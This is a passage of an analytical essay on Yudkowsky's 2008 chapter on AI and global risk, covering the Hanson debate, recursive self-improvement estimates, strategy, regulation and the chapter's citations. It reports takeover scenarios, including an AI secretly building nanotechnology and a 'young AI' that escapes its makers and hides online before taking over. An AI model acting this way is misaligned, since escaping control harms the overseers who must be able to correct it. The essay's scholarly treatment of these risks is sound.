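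Yudkowsky thinks the picture of AI as a human genius is the most popular because it makes a good story, with an enemy strong enough to frighten the heroes but weak enough for them to defeat. If it were accurate, a hostile AI would be about as dangerous as a hostile human genius. He asks why an AI would advance all the way from an amoeba to a village idiot and then stop at Einstein. The gap between species seems to him the closest comparison, but nobody can base a detailed forecast on it because it implies that we wouldn't understand the AI.

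Yudkowsky argues that someone could in principle build a brain the size of a human's that ran a million times as fast. The fastest nerve cells fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, about one two-millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, uses over a million times the minimum energy that physics requires. The faster brain would experience a year every 31 seconds and a thousand years in about eight and a half hours. Vinge called this sort of mind "weak superintelligence", because it thinks like a person, only faster, and he doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

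Yudkowsky argues that a fast-thinking AI would not depend on slow human hands for long, because it would use its ingenuity to get quicker tools. He sketches how it might use ordinary commercial services and a few unwitting helpers to start building molecular machines, which would build better ones. He guesses that this might take a week, or about 19,000 years at the AI's speed of thought. The AI could then rearrange matter as it liked, and people would die because they are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else". He admits that this is only one scenario he thought of.

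The speed figures give an upper limit, but not how close a real machine would come to it. A computer can switch a million times as fast as a nerve cell and still need many switches to do what one nerve cell does. The sketch also leaves out failed experiments. Even a genius learns some things only by trying them, and thinking faster doesn't make the trials any shorter.

### Hanson's objection

In November 2008, four months after Oxford published the book, Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long debate on the subject, which they later published as a book. Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were investors and that a company called UberTool had pitched them a plan. The company had found a set of tools that were good for improving one another. It would keep the improvements secret and continue until its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade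 anyone that this had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then described Douglas Engelbart, who had come close to trying it. By 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to make better computer tools, and he ran a skilled team with that aim. In 1968 the team showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few brilliant ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He counted at most three episodes in history when mutual improvement of this kind changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked why anyone who finds UberTool absurd should find a small team of AI minds more believable.

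Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the leader in a race pulls ahead. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and shrinks when rivals can copy one another or share standards. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every competitor. Hanson thinks farming and industry spread more evenly mainly because information had become harder to contain.

Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains. Yudkowsky also expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart had with fellow scientists. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he did not see why AIs would build on past successes any better than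 teams of people with tools. They argued about it again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky wrote a long technical report on the question in 2013.

So far, AI improvements have arrived more in the way Hanson expected. Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists the length of task that the best models could complete, measured by the time a person would need.

| Year | Model | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
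| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| 2026 (to May) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The figure rose eight- to tenfold each year until 2025, which is very fast but fairly steady. OpenAI made the first four models in the table, and its rival Anthropic, which Clark helped to found, made the last. No team has worked in secret and come out ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky can answer that none of these systems has passed the threshold he was writing about, and that a pile with a k of 0.9 also gives off steadily more radiation as physicists add uranium. The table isn't enough to tell whether he is right, but it does show that AI went from answering questions to doing half a day's work without the sudden leap he thought might come even when people were doing the improving.

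### Large computers

Yudkowsky called the idea that large computers were the key to AI "an extremely questionable assumption." He thought futurists talked about hardware because it is easy to measure, while nobody can graph how well researchers understand intelligence. He also wrote that dangerous AI would not require large, visible installations like particle accelerators. Computers were already in people's watches and dishwashers, and "only" knowledge was missing. He compared this to a world where cars ran on uranium before anyone had thought of the chain reaction. This was one reason he had no faith in controls on supercomputers.

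The chapter was wrong about what it takes to build the most capable AI. Companies now train the leading models in conspicuous data centres that can draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

Better methods have still mattered about as much as more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues quote one estimate that the world's total of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and another that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. They calculate that better methods alone have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700. Yesterday's supercomputer becomes tomorrow's laptop, as Yudkowsky wrote, and a group content to be several years behind the leaders needs no giant data centre. But his main fear was the first AI to pass the threshold, and with present methods that AI would come from a very large data centre.

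The steady growth in chips also matters for his story about the sudden purchase. At 3.3-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes nearly six years. A single company could increase its computing power faster than that, but nobody has bought a thousand times more overnight, because chip factories couldn't supply it.

His other claim about hardware has held up very well. He asked readers to think about the minimum understanding needed to build AI, which falls as computers improve, instead of the minimum hardware. At the extreme, natural selection produced human intelligence through enormous trial and error, with no understanding. Better computers make it easier to build an AI by brute force, but he saw no obvious reason why they would make it easier to build a friendly one. This fits the past decade, when companies made neural networks far more capable by making them larger and training them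 longer, while nobody could explain in detail how they worked.

The two claims are in tension. If builders can make up for a lack of understanding with computing power, then large computers matter a great deal, because everyone lacked that understanding. Yudkowsky seems to have thought mainly about what a group that understood intelligence would need. He may still be right that such a group could manage with little computing power, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

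### Is AI research feeding on itself?

AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that its Claude models write 80 per cent of its code, up from under 5 per cent before it released its coding tool Claude Code, and that each employee produces about eight times as much code. Whether this is recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term whenever better models lead to better research, while others use it only when the process runs without people or keeps getting faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts an AI that builds a new system as well as one that edits its own files, and accepts that the result might not be explosive growth. Yudkowsky's loop already exists by the loosest definition, but he was writing about the strictest.

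Cunningham, who works at METR, and eight co-authors avoid the term and ask when progress would keep accelerating with the number of researchers and the amount of computing held fixed. Two effects compete. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each discovery tends to make the next one harder, while better AI makes research quicker. They measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if:

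direct effect of past discoveries on new ones + (effect of discoveries on AI ability × effect of AI ability on new discoveries) > 1

At exactly 1, progress continues at a constant percentage each year, and below 1 it gradually dies out. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1. If it were 0.4 for AI, the loop through better models would have to supply more than 0.6 to bring the total above 1. In this model, an explosion may not happen even when AI does all the research, because ideas might run short faster than the AI improves. Good, by contrast, wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

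Cunningham and his co-authors then make a rough estimate. They measure ability with an index of a model's results on many tests, compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9 per cent. Dividing 9 by 15 gives 0.6, which plays much the same role as k in the pile. Each improvement would set off 0.6 of another, and the total would come to 2.5 times the original. AI would then multiply what people and new computers contribute, but its progress would not sustain its own acceleration.

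The 0.6 is uncertain, because the paper describes its calculation as back-of-the-envelope and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. The paper also finds that the gain has been rising lately, so it doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Still, the figure is the best available answer to a question Yudkowsky could only illustrate with a reactor. By this estimate, AI research had probably not reached the threshold by September 2026.

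Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies a version of k, the multiplication factor from nuclear physics, to AI research. He takes the gain in research productivity from better AI, multiplies it by the share of that gain that reaches the next model after review, testing and training, and divides by the rate at which research gets harder. If the result is above 1, a small improvement grows from one generation of models to the next. His model also has a fixed delay before an improvement comes back as a better research tool, which limits the pace however much money or labour a company adds. If the result were 1.5 and the delay six months, the effect of an improvement could double no faster than about every ten months. Growth on Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks would need a delay of days.

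Burtsev also finds that rising difficulty can bring the number back below 1, so an explosion might die out. Laboratories that learn from one another can push the whole field above 1 while each alone is still below it. This combines Hanson's view with Yudkowsky's, because improvements leak between competitors, as Hanson expected, and the leaks keep the reaction going.

Economists now disagree largely about bottlenecks. Suppose training a model needs two processes of ten hours each and AI makes one of them almost instant. The total falls from twenty hours to ten, and speeding up that process further will not help much. Cunningham and his colleagues expect AI to be best at tasks where someone can quickly check the result, such as making a program run faster, so they think short spurts of growth are likely. They also cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research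 computing on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs, and even an AI researcher that thought a million times as fast as a person would have to wait for its experiments.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) turns this into two conditions. AI must make research computing more effective faster than ideas become harder to find, and it must also be quick enough in taking over the remaining tasks that only people can do. The slower of the two sets the pace, however fast the other is. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are less worried about bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads fast enough. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. This doesn't contradict the estimate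 of 0.6, because the simulation starts from fully automated research, which nobody has yet, and lets a growing economy fund more research.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reviews other academic objections to the intelligence explosion in an appendix. Some academics argue that self-improvement has built-in limits, for instance because a system may struggle to judge whether a change has improved it. Others, including Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, who reviewed the 2008 book, object that people treat the danger as a single sequence of events in which every step must happen. They prefer to map many separate routes to catastrophe. This is a useful correction for readers of Yudkowsky's chapter, since a machine with the wrong goal could do great harm even if it improved slowly, though people would have more time to notice.

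Yudkowsky told readers not to count on that time, because people living through past technological revolutions usually had no warning far in advance. For AI in general this has turned out too pessimistic. The public has been able to watch the models improve year by year, and companies publish figures on how much of their own work the models do. But Burtsev's model gives Yudkowsky's caution some support. Just above the threshold, the extra growth is so slight that it looks like ordinary progress, as it does in the table after 100 rounds. Very fast progress is also possible below the threshold, so Burtsev thinks researchers would have to measure the strength of the loop directly, across several generations of models. In a July note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill wrote that AI companies had released a lot of useful data on how AI affects their research but could release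 much more.

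## What did the chapter say should be done?

Yudkowsky wanted people to build AI, provided they first learned how to make it friendly. He argued that neglecting the subject would leave them unprepared for the danger and without their best tool against the other risks in Bostrom and Ćirković's book. He thought a Friendly AI that could build molecular machines could handle any problem solvable by creative thinking or moving atoms. He expected it to eliminate all disease, including cancer, because the underlying problem is that nobody can reprogram cells.

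Yudkowsky argues in his conclusion that humanity needs help of this kind. He asks readers to imagine a person who never ages but would eventually die in an accident. To live a million years, that person would have to cut the yearly chance of a fatal accident to almost nothing. The human species is in the same position now that it has hydrogen bombs and laboratories that can make dangerous viruses. If the chance of extinction from all causes were one in 1,000 each year, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million. Yudkowsky doubts that human institutions could ever be so careful, and suspects that the real choice is "becoming smarter or becoming extinct".

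The argument assumes that the yearly risk stays high unless something smarter than people brings it down. Even if that is right, it gives little reason to hurry. At a risk of one in 1,000 a year, waiting 50 years would carry about a 5 per cent chance of extinction. If 50 more years of research cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than about five percentage points, waiting would be safer.

### Friendly AI before AGI

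Yudkowsky wanted researchers to solve Friendly AI before anyone built an AGI. He considered it acceptable to succeed at both or fail at both, but unacceptable to succeed at AI and fail at Friendly AI. Faster computers make the unacceptable outcome more likely because they help people build an AI without understanding it.

Yudkowsky wanted work on Friendly AI to start before AI existed, because the theory would take years to develop and might be needed without much warning. People often told him there was no need to worry yet, which he called "misguided or downright suicidal". He also didn't think engineers could add friendliness to a finished design. He compared this to the Y2K problem, in which programmers had stored years as two digits and others had to make expensive repairs before 2000. His nightmare was that the field would perfect powerful techniques that could produce an unfriendly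 AI but not a friendly one, and researchers would have to redo 30 years of work. He thought neural networks might be one such technique, because nobody can see how they reach their decisions.

Yudkowsky also says the builders must not count on being able to monitor the AI against its will, rewrite it, threaten it with force or keep control of its reward button. They should assume that it can read and change all of its own code. He welcomes other precautions but considers the essential one to be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone. This standard follows if the AI may become far stronger than its makers. For an AI only somewhat more capable than people, monitoring and restricted access could prevent a good deal of harm, and demanding a perfect motive first might mean doing without useful protection.

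### How many people have to cooperate?

Yudkowsky sorts plans for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if one person or small group refuses, and he considers such strategies unworkable, though people keep proposing them. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large body, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the member states of the United Nations. It can work, but it may take decades of work. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to do a particular task. He usually prefers local strategies because raising 100 million dollars, though hard, is much easier than changing world politics.

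Which kind would work for AI depends on how much damage a single AI could do and whether friendly AIs could stop hostile ones.

| Scenario | What one unfriendly AI could do | What friendly AIs could do | What safety requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Limited damage | Protect people, if they are the majority | Most AIs are friendly |
| Easy local | Limited damage | One, working with human institutions, could hold off any number of hostile AIs | Someone builds a friendly AI |
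| Difficult local | Wipe out humanity, if it is first past a key threshold | The first one past it could prevent hostile AIs or otherwise keep people safe | The first AI past the threshold is friendly |
| Unanimous | Wipe out humanity despite the friendly AIs | Neither stop it nor stop people building more AIs | Nobody ever builds an unfriendly AI |

In the majoritarian case, ordinary law would help. Governments could make researchers publish their plans for keeping an AI friendly, or punish those whose AIs caused damage. Some mistakes would still happen, but society would survive them, as it survives crime. Yudkowsky compares the unanimous case to dealing cards from a deck, because anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs. Building AIs that refuse to grow beyond a fixed limit would not help in that case unless they were strong enough to stop the unlimited ones.

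Yudkowsky planned for the difficult local case, in which the first AI to cross some threshold gains a lead no rival can overcome, so that AI must be friendly. The threshold might be the point at which each self-improvement leads to more, or it might be a practical advantage. For example, one AI might invent nanotechnology six hours before its rival and use those hours to shut the rival down, or it might take over the Internet's computers and leave none for a competitor. His historical example was *Homo sapiens*, which reached language and technology slightly ahead of its relatives and has had no serious competitor since. If no AI gained such a lead, he thought people could switch to making most AIs friendly.

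People have more influence over whether one defector can destroy the world than Yudkowsky allows. He says it is a natural fact about AI, like the speed of light, and not something people decide. But a single extremist with a laptop is dangerous only if a laptop is enough and laboratories, power stations and computer networks are easy to attack. People decide much of that, so they can move the world part of the way from one row of the table to another.

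### Which technology should come first

He applies the same categories to other inventions. Speeding up a good technology is a local task, slowing a dangerous one takes a majority, and abandoning one takes everybody. He therefore thinks people should ask which inventions they would like to arrive first and how much they can change the order.

He wanted Friendly AI to come before molecular nanotechnology. Nanotechnologists hoped to develop defences before weapons, but he noted that guns existed for centuries before bulletproof vests and that there was still no shield against a nuclear explosion. A Friendly AI would help people manage nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make AI friendly and would supply enormous computing power to anyone who wanted to build an AI by brute force. He joked that every eighteen months "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one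 point". He imagined a well-meaning international consortium that prevented every direct danger from nanotechnology but let the tiny computers built with it spread, after which somebody used them to build an unfriendly AI.

Some readers would have preferred to make people smarter first and leave AI to them. The August draft has a section on this idea, which is not among the fourteen in the printed chapter. The most extreme plan it considers is to scan a human brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and then improve it. Running the scanned brain would take more computing power than the brain has, and the scanning technology would already have shown researchers in detail how brains work, so somebody would probably have built an AI by then. Improving the brain could also drive the person mad, since changing the balance of a few chemicals can already bring on mental illness. Yudkowsky compares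 the plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747 while keeping it alive and able to fly as fast as the plane, when it would be easier to build the plane from scratch.

The extreme case is easier to argue against than the milder methods, such as drugs or connecting a brain to a computer. Yudkowsky worried that these would do too little, take too long or fail to win regulators' approval. He held this view loosely and wrote that he might change jobs if someone found a method that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter. But he refused to stop work on Friendly AI in the hope that cleverer people would arrive in time, because that plan would fail catastrophically if they were late.

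### Advice on research

Yudkowsky wrote that Friendly AI needed people who understood decision theory, evolutionary biology, psychology and computer science, and that no university course taught that mixture. He cited the "ten-year rule", a finding that outstanding work in fields from mathematics to tennis takes at least ten years of effort. Researchers would therefore have to start training full-time long before anyone urgently needed them.

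Yudkowsky didn't think a great deal of money would speed up work on Friendly AI. If the Gates Foundation offered 100 million dollars for it, he writes, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to fit, and the field would fill with false solutions. He wanted multi-year grants for promising young scientists who had become interested on their own, which would take considerably more money than the field had but far less than a Manhattan Project.

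This is hard to reconcile with his argument for local strategies, which assumes that 100 million dollars is easier to get than a political victory. If the money can't hire the right researchers, the local strategy is slow too, perhaps as slow as building a political movement. By his ten-year rule, people who began training when he wrote the draft would have been ready around 2016.

### Regulation, then and now

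In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky was close to indifferent about regulation. He would "certainly not argue in favor" of restricting the use of supercomputers for AI research. He thought the benefit doubtful and expected the whole AI community to fight the idea. But if such a proposal somehow came close to becoming law, he would not put significant effort into opposing it, because he didn't expect people working on Friendly AI to need supercomputers. He also thought such restrictions could not prevent AI forever, since ordinary computers would catch up.

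His institute took a similar line in 2010. Yudkowsky and colleagues mentioned the computer scientist Bill Joy, who in 2000 had suggested restricting dangerous technologies worldwide, but argued that AI's benefits and the advantage it would give whoever had it would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. Their main approach was still to promote Friendly AI, but they also wanted research into international cooperation to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

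By 2025 Yudkowsky wanted the treaty. According to Kraus, he and Soares propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. In the 2008 chapter's terms this is a halt, a kind of plan that Yudkowsky wrote there tends to need impossible unanimity.

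Much of his reasoning is the same. He still expects a threshold beyond which nobody can correct a mistake, and still thinks the first attempt has to succeed. But he has given up hope of solving the problem in time. In 2006 he thought "mere fallible humans" could build a Friendly AI if they came to understand intelligence exactly. In April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, the problem of steering an AI's goals, "or even try very hard". He and Soares now call the problem insurmountable with anything like humanity's current knowledge and skill. The most capable AI has also come from neural networks, much as in his nightmare scenario.

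Hardware has also changed since the chapter was written. In 2006 Yudkowsky could imagine regulators controlling a few extremely expensive supercomputers, but he thought this would not be enough because ordinary computers already supplied the raw materials for AI. The leading systems now need very large numbers of specialised chips, so a treaty might work without everyone's consent if the states that make and buy the chips agreed. This holds only while dangerous AI needs so many chips, and better methods keep reducing the number.

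Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are too confident. He argues that people might use near-future AI systems to help with alignment, and that visible disruption on the way to superintelligence could alarm the public into supporting less drastic rules. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to find the solution by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell a right solution from a wrong one. If that reply is correct, it also counts against the 2008 plan, because the researchers building the first Friendly AI would have had to recognise a right solution.

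### Was it a sound plan?

People still disagree about what the institute was aiming at in those years and whether it was wise. The argument for building a Friendly AI first is that the plan needed to succeed only once. A safety measure that every developer must adopt is open to the objection that someone won't, but a Friendly AI built first could protect people from whatever others built later. Some people who oppose slowing AI today also argue that delay would burden the most careful developers most, and that computing power would accumulate in the meantime and make the next advance more abrupt.

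Critics answer that a Friendly AI could give this protection only if it had enough power to stop everyone else, so a small group would in effect choose the world's future. Hibbard had objected to the institute's politics on similar grounds. In *SIAI critique*, a page about his arguments with the institute, he accuses it of "contempt for the democratic process" and says the debate reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He had drafted an enforceable regulation for safe AI at the institute's request. The Friendly AI plan also gave every group that trusted its own intentions a reason to race, the danger Yudkowsky and colleagues warned about in 2010.

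Goertzel thought nobody could create a Friendly AI with current knowledge, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Friendly artificial intelligence* archived in 2013. He suggested that people might instead build an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers, to guard against other risks and hold back other AIs until the safety problems were solved. This would answer Yudkowsky's objection to limited AIs if the nanny could stop stronger ones from appearing. But its makers would still have to give it the right goals, and it would concentrate power just as much as a Friendly AI would.

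The most serious objection to Yudkowsky's plan is that it fails the test he applied to another one. He rejected waiting for enhanced humans because that would be fatal if AI arrived first. Friendly AI would also fail if AI arrived before the theory was finished, and he expected the theory to need years of work by people who had not yet begun training. He could fairly say that in 2006 a halt looked impossible and that research was the only thing a few people could do. But controls on large computers were the one measure he discussed that might have given researchers more time to finish the theory, and he chose not to argue for them.

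## Who cited the chapter, and for what?

Hibbard, Loosemore and most of Yudkowsky's other early critics answered him in emails, on blogs or on their own websites. Academics more often just cited the chapter. A citation index shows who cited a work but not why, so the total alone means little.

### How many citations

PhilArchive, a free archive of philosophy papers that shares an index with the PhilPapers database, showed 37 citations for the chapter on 14 November 2025. The number varies slightly from page to page. Its record for Yudkowsky's chapter showed 35 in February 2025, and its list of citing works had 34 entries in November. The table gives the same index's November 2025 figures for other works on the subject.

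| Work | Citations in the index |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) | 308 |
| David Chalmers's paper on the singularity (2010) | 122 |
| Bostrom's paper defining existential risk (2002) | 80 |
| Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) | 42 or 44 |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey of AI experts (2016) | 39 |
| Yudkowsky's chapter (2008) | 37 |
| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on AI that only answers questions (2012) | 18 |

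"The Superintelligent Will" appeared four years after the chapter and now has slightly more citations. PhilArchive listed 44 citations for it on one page and 42 on another three days later, so a difference of two or three isn't meaningful. It has averaged about 3.4 citations a year since publication, against 2.2 for the chapter. *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom brought such ideas to a general audience, has over eight times as many citations as the chapter.

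The index mainly covers philosophy, so these figures are minimums and probably miss many citations by computer scientists. It also dates *Superintelligence* to 2003, eleven years too early, so its records are not fully reliable.

Few people were writing about global catastrophic risks when the chapter came out. For *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2024) searched a free catalogue of academic writing for every document that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They got 3,437 results, some of them irrelevant. The literature grew from around ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. They credit Bostrom and Ćirković's book with making "global catastrophic risk" a prominent term, and they think later authors mostly refer back to the founding works for definitions. Such citations name the book's editors, so the book could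 become well known without anyone reading the AI chapter.

PhilArchive lists 34 works that cite the chapter, 31 of them with dates. Only six of the dated works are from 2014 or earlier, while sixteen are from 2017 to 2020. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and many of the later authors probably found the chapter through his work.

### Who is on the list

The earliest entry is *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, a 2010 paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* by Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. The paper starts from Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers held no post at the Singularity Institute, but an invitation to speak at its 2009 conference, the Singularity Summit, prompted him to work on the subject.

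Four of the six works from 2014 or earlier have an author from one of the two institutes closest to the chapter. Bostrom wrote one alone and another with his FHI colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, wrote the third with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute. Yampolskiy and Fox called for AI systems with human-friendly values that would provably survive self-improvement, which is very close to the aim of Friendly AI. Bostrom wrote the fourth, *Why We Need Friendly AI*, with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and its title uses Yudkowsky's term.

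Most of the later authors had not worked for MIRI, though Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote a 2017 paper on astronomical suffering, had. Ten of the 34 works appeared in one journal, *AI and Society*, and four in *Ethics and Information Technology*. The later authors' subjects include killing in war, corporations as moral agents, the technological resurrection of the dead, and underwater refuges in which a few people might survive a catastrophe. Authors writing about refuges or corporations had little reason to examine how fast an AI might improve itself.

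A title on the list can look like a reply to Yudkowsky when the work is mainly about something else. Oliver Li's *Problems with "Friendly AI"* (2021) mostly deals with AI systems that imitate human friendship, which two other philosophers had recommended under the same name. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, is a more direct challenge. They argue that mathematics cannot adequately model a system as complex as the human mind. If so, nobody can build a machine with general intelligence, and the problem Yudkowsky describes will never arise.

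Wolfhart Totschnig, a philosopher with two papers on the list, disputes Yudkowsky and Bostrom's view that an AI would refuse to change its goals. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he argues that a general AI might well revise even its final goal as it came to understand the world better. If so, Friendly AI is harder to achieve than Yudkowsky thought, because an AI that started with good goals might not keep them. An AI with bad goals might also improve, though nobody could count on that. In his 2019 paper, Totschnig calls superintelligence a political problem. He thinks people would need to establish peaceful relations with a new kind of agent, and that trying to control it could cause the disaster they feared.

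### What authors wanted from the chapter

Most AI students probably came across the chapter through Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Yudkowsky had mentioned the 2003 edition in a footnote, and Russell and Norvig cited him in the third edition, published in 2009. They report his view that engineers should design friendliness into an AI from the start, and add that designers should expect their own work to have flaws and the machine to change as it learns.

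They conclude that the task is one of mechanism design, economists' term for writing rules under which people or machines with their own aims produce a good result. The designer would set up checks and balances and give the machines goals that stay friendly as they change.

This is a fair account of when Yudkowsky wanted the work done, but in his plan checks and balances were only an extra precaution. Russell and Norvig's version is closer to ordinary engineering, in which designers assume that parts will fail and add others to catch the failures. Many readers would find it easier to accept than a demand for an AI that never wants to do harm.

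Bostrom cites the chapter in "The Superintelligent Will" for one example, Yudkowsky's passage about the magazine-cover alien, which he calls "a nice illustration" of the habit of expecting machines to have human motives. Bostrom adds that an alien would at least be the product of evolution, so it might care about food, injury or its young, and about its reputation if it lived in groups, while an AI need not care about any of these.

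Bostrom cites different sources for other ideas that one might have expected him to credit to the chapter. He cites 2011 work by Daniel Dewey and Yudkowsky on the difficulty of giving a machine the right goals. He credits two 2008 papers by Steve Omohundro for explaining why agents with different goals would seek some of the same things.

He also opens with a space of all possible minds in which humans form a small cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in it, though their personalities seem vastly different to us. Yudkowsky had drawn nearly the same picture in the chapter, and Bostrom gives no source for it at that point. The two men had known each other's work for years, so it is hard to say who influenced whom. But authors often don't cite anyone when they borrow a general way of thinking, so citation counts will miss that kind of influence.

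Turchin and Denkenberger rely on the chapter much more heavily in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They cite it six times in their first two sections and call both it and *Superintelligence* "canonical". They take from the two works an account of how AI will develop, in which one system gains the ability to improve itself, leaves its rivals far behind and becomes in effect a world government. They use this account as the baseline for comparing other possibilities.

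Turchin and Denkenberger divide this account into three stages. The first is narrow AI, which can do only particular tasks. The second is "young AI", which is somewhat more capable than people and has to fight for its survival. It turns against its makers, escapes their control and hides on the Internet until it is strong enough to take over. The last stage is mature AI. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Yudkowsky's chapter for the hiding stage and for the idea that the rapid improvement might take only days or weeks.

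They then disagree with the emphasis of the works they started from. They write that public debate tends to be about either unemployment or a superintelligence with some random goal, such as making paperclips, and they find several dozen other ways AI could cause a global catastrophe. For example, long before any machine improved itself, a computer virus with some AI in it might read people's email, write convincing messages in the style of their friends, and spread to cars, drones and other equipment that can hurt people.

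Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that no single strategy will prevent all the disasters on their list. Yudkowsky had hoped that one Friendly AI, built first, could deal with whatever came afterwards, but it could not prevent a disaster that came before it. They do not press this objection. Their list also includes a machine that covers the universe in smiley faces because someone told it to maximise happiness. This changes the original story slightly, since Hibbard's plan had used smiles and other expressions.

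Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's *AI Safety* (2024) mentions the chapter once, in a footnote to the remark that people are trying to make AI safe and align its goals with ours. The footnote refers readers to two recent books and to the chapter's discussion of "friendly AI". The paper credits the warning about danger to Bostrom and calls his 2014 book the classic source. PhilArchive's list of 34 includes neither this paper nor Turchin and Denkenberger's, so it is incomplete.

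Cappelen and his co-authors make an argument that is relevant to Yudkowsky's plan, though they don't discuss him. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher and so fall further, so it would be kinder to refuse. They argue that AI safety measures may work the same way. If some failure is bound to happen, and failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, then postponing the first failure makes it more harmful. They count an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.

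Safety measures that would make the first failure twice as bad would reduce its expected harm only if they had a better than even chance of preventing it for good. This calculation leaves out later failures and what people might learn from a small failure. Cappelen and his co-authors consider replies of both kinds, which they call holism.

They also consider the reply that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, but they doubt it. Safety depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators, whose reliability has limits. Near-perfect safety is like hitting the centre of a dartboard, where each smaller ring is much harder to hit than the last, whereas a powerful machine can do great damage without aiming. Yudkowsky would probably agree with the dartboard comparison, though he still thought people could build a Friendly AI when he wrote the chapter.

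The climbing argument applies mainly to weaker AI systems, whose failures people would survive, but Yudkowsky thought more powerful systems posed the greatest danger. Cappelen and his co-authors admit in a footnote that once a fall is high enough to kill the climber, extra height makes no difference. Similarly, if the first AI past some threshold could already kill everyone, postponing that failure would not make it worse, and it would give researchers more time.

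Writers could explain Yudkowsky's ideas without the Oxford chapter by citing his other texts. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, presents Yudkowsky's work of the 2000s through two papers issued by Yudkowsky's own institute, not an academic publisher. One is his 2001 design for a Friendly AI. The other introduced coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, but only where their wishes agreed. Burden then turns to Bostrom and ends that period with *Superintelligence*.

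### The 2012 reprint and Allen's reply

Springer published part of the chapter again in 2012 as *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. The reprint has 15 pages, while the chapter has 38. Its abstract is simply the opening of the chapter. It omits a joke from the draft in which Yudkowsky's father, a physicist, asks why people invent their own theories of physics but not of chemistry. (They do, Yudkowsky adds.)

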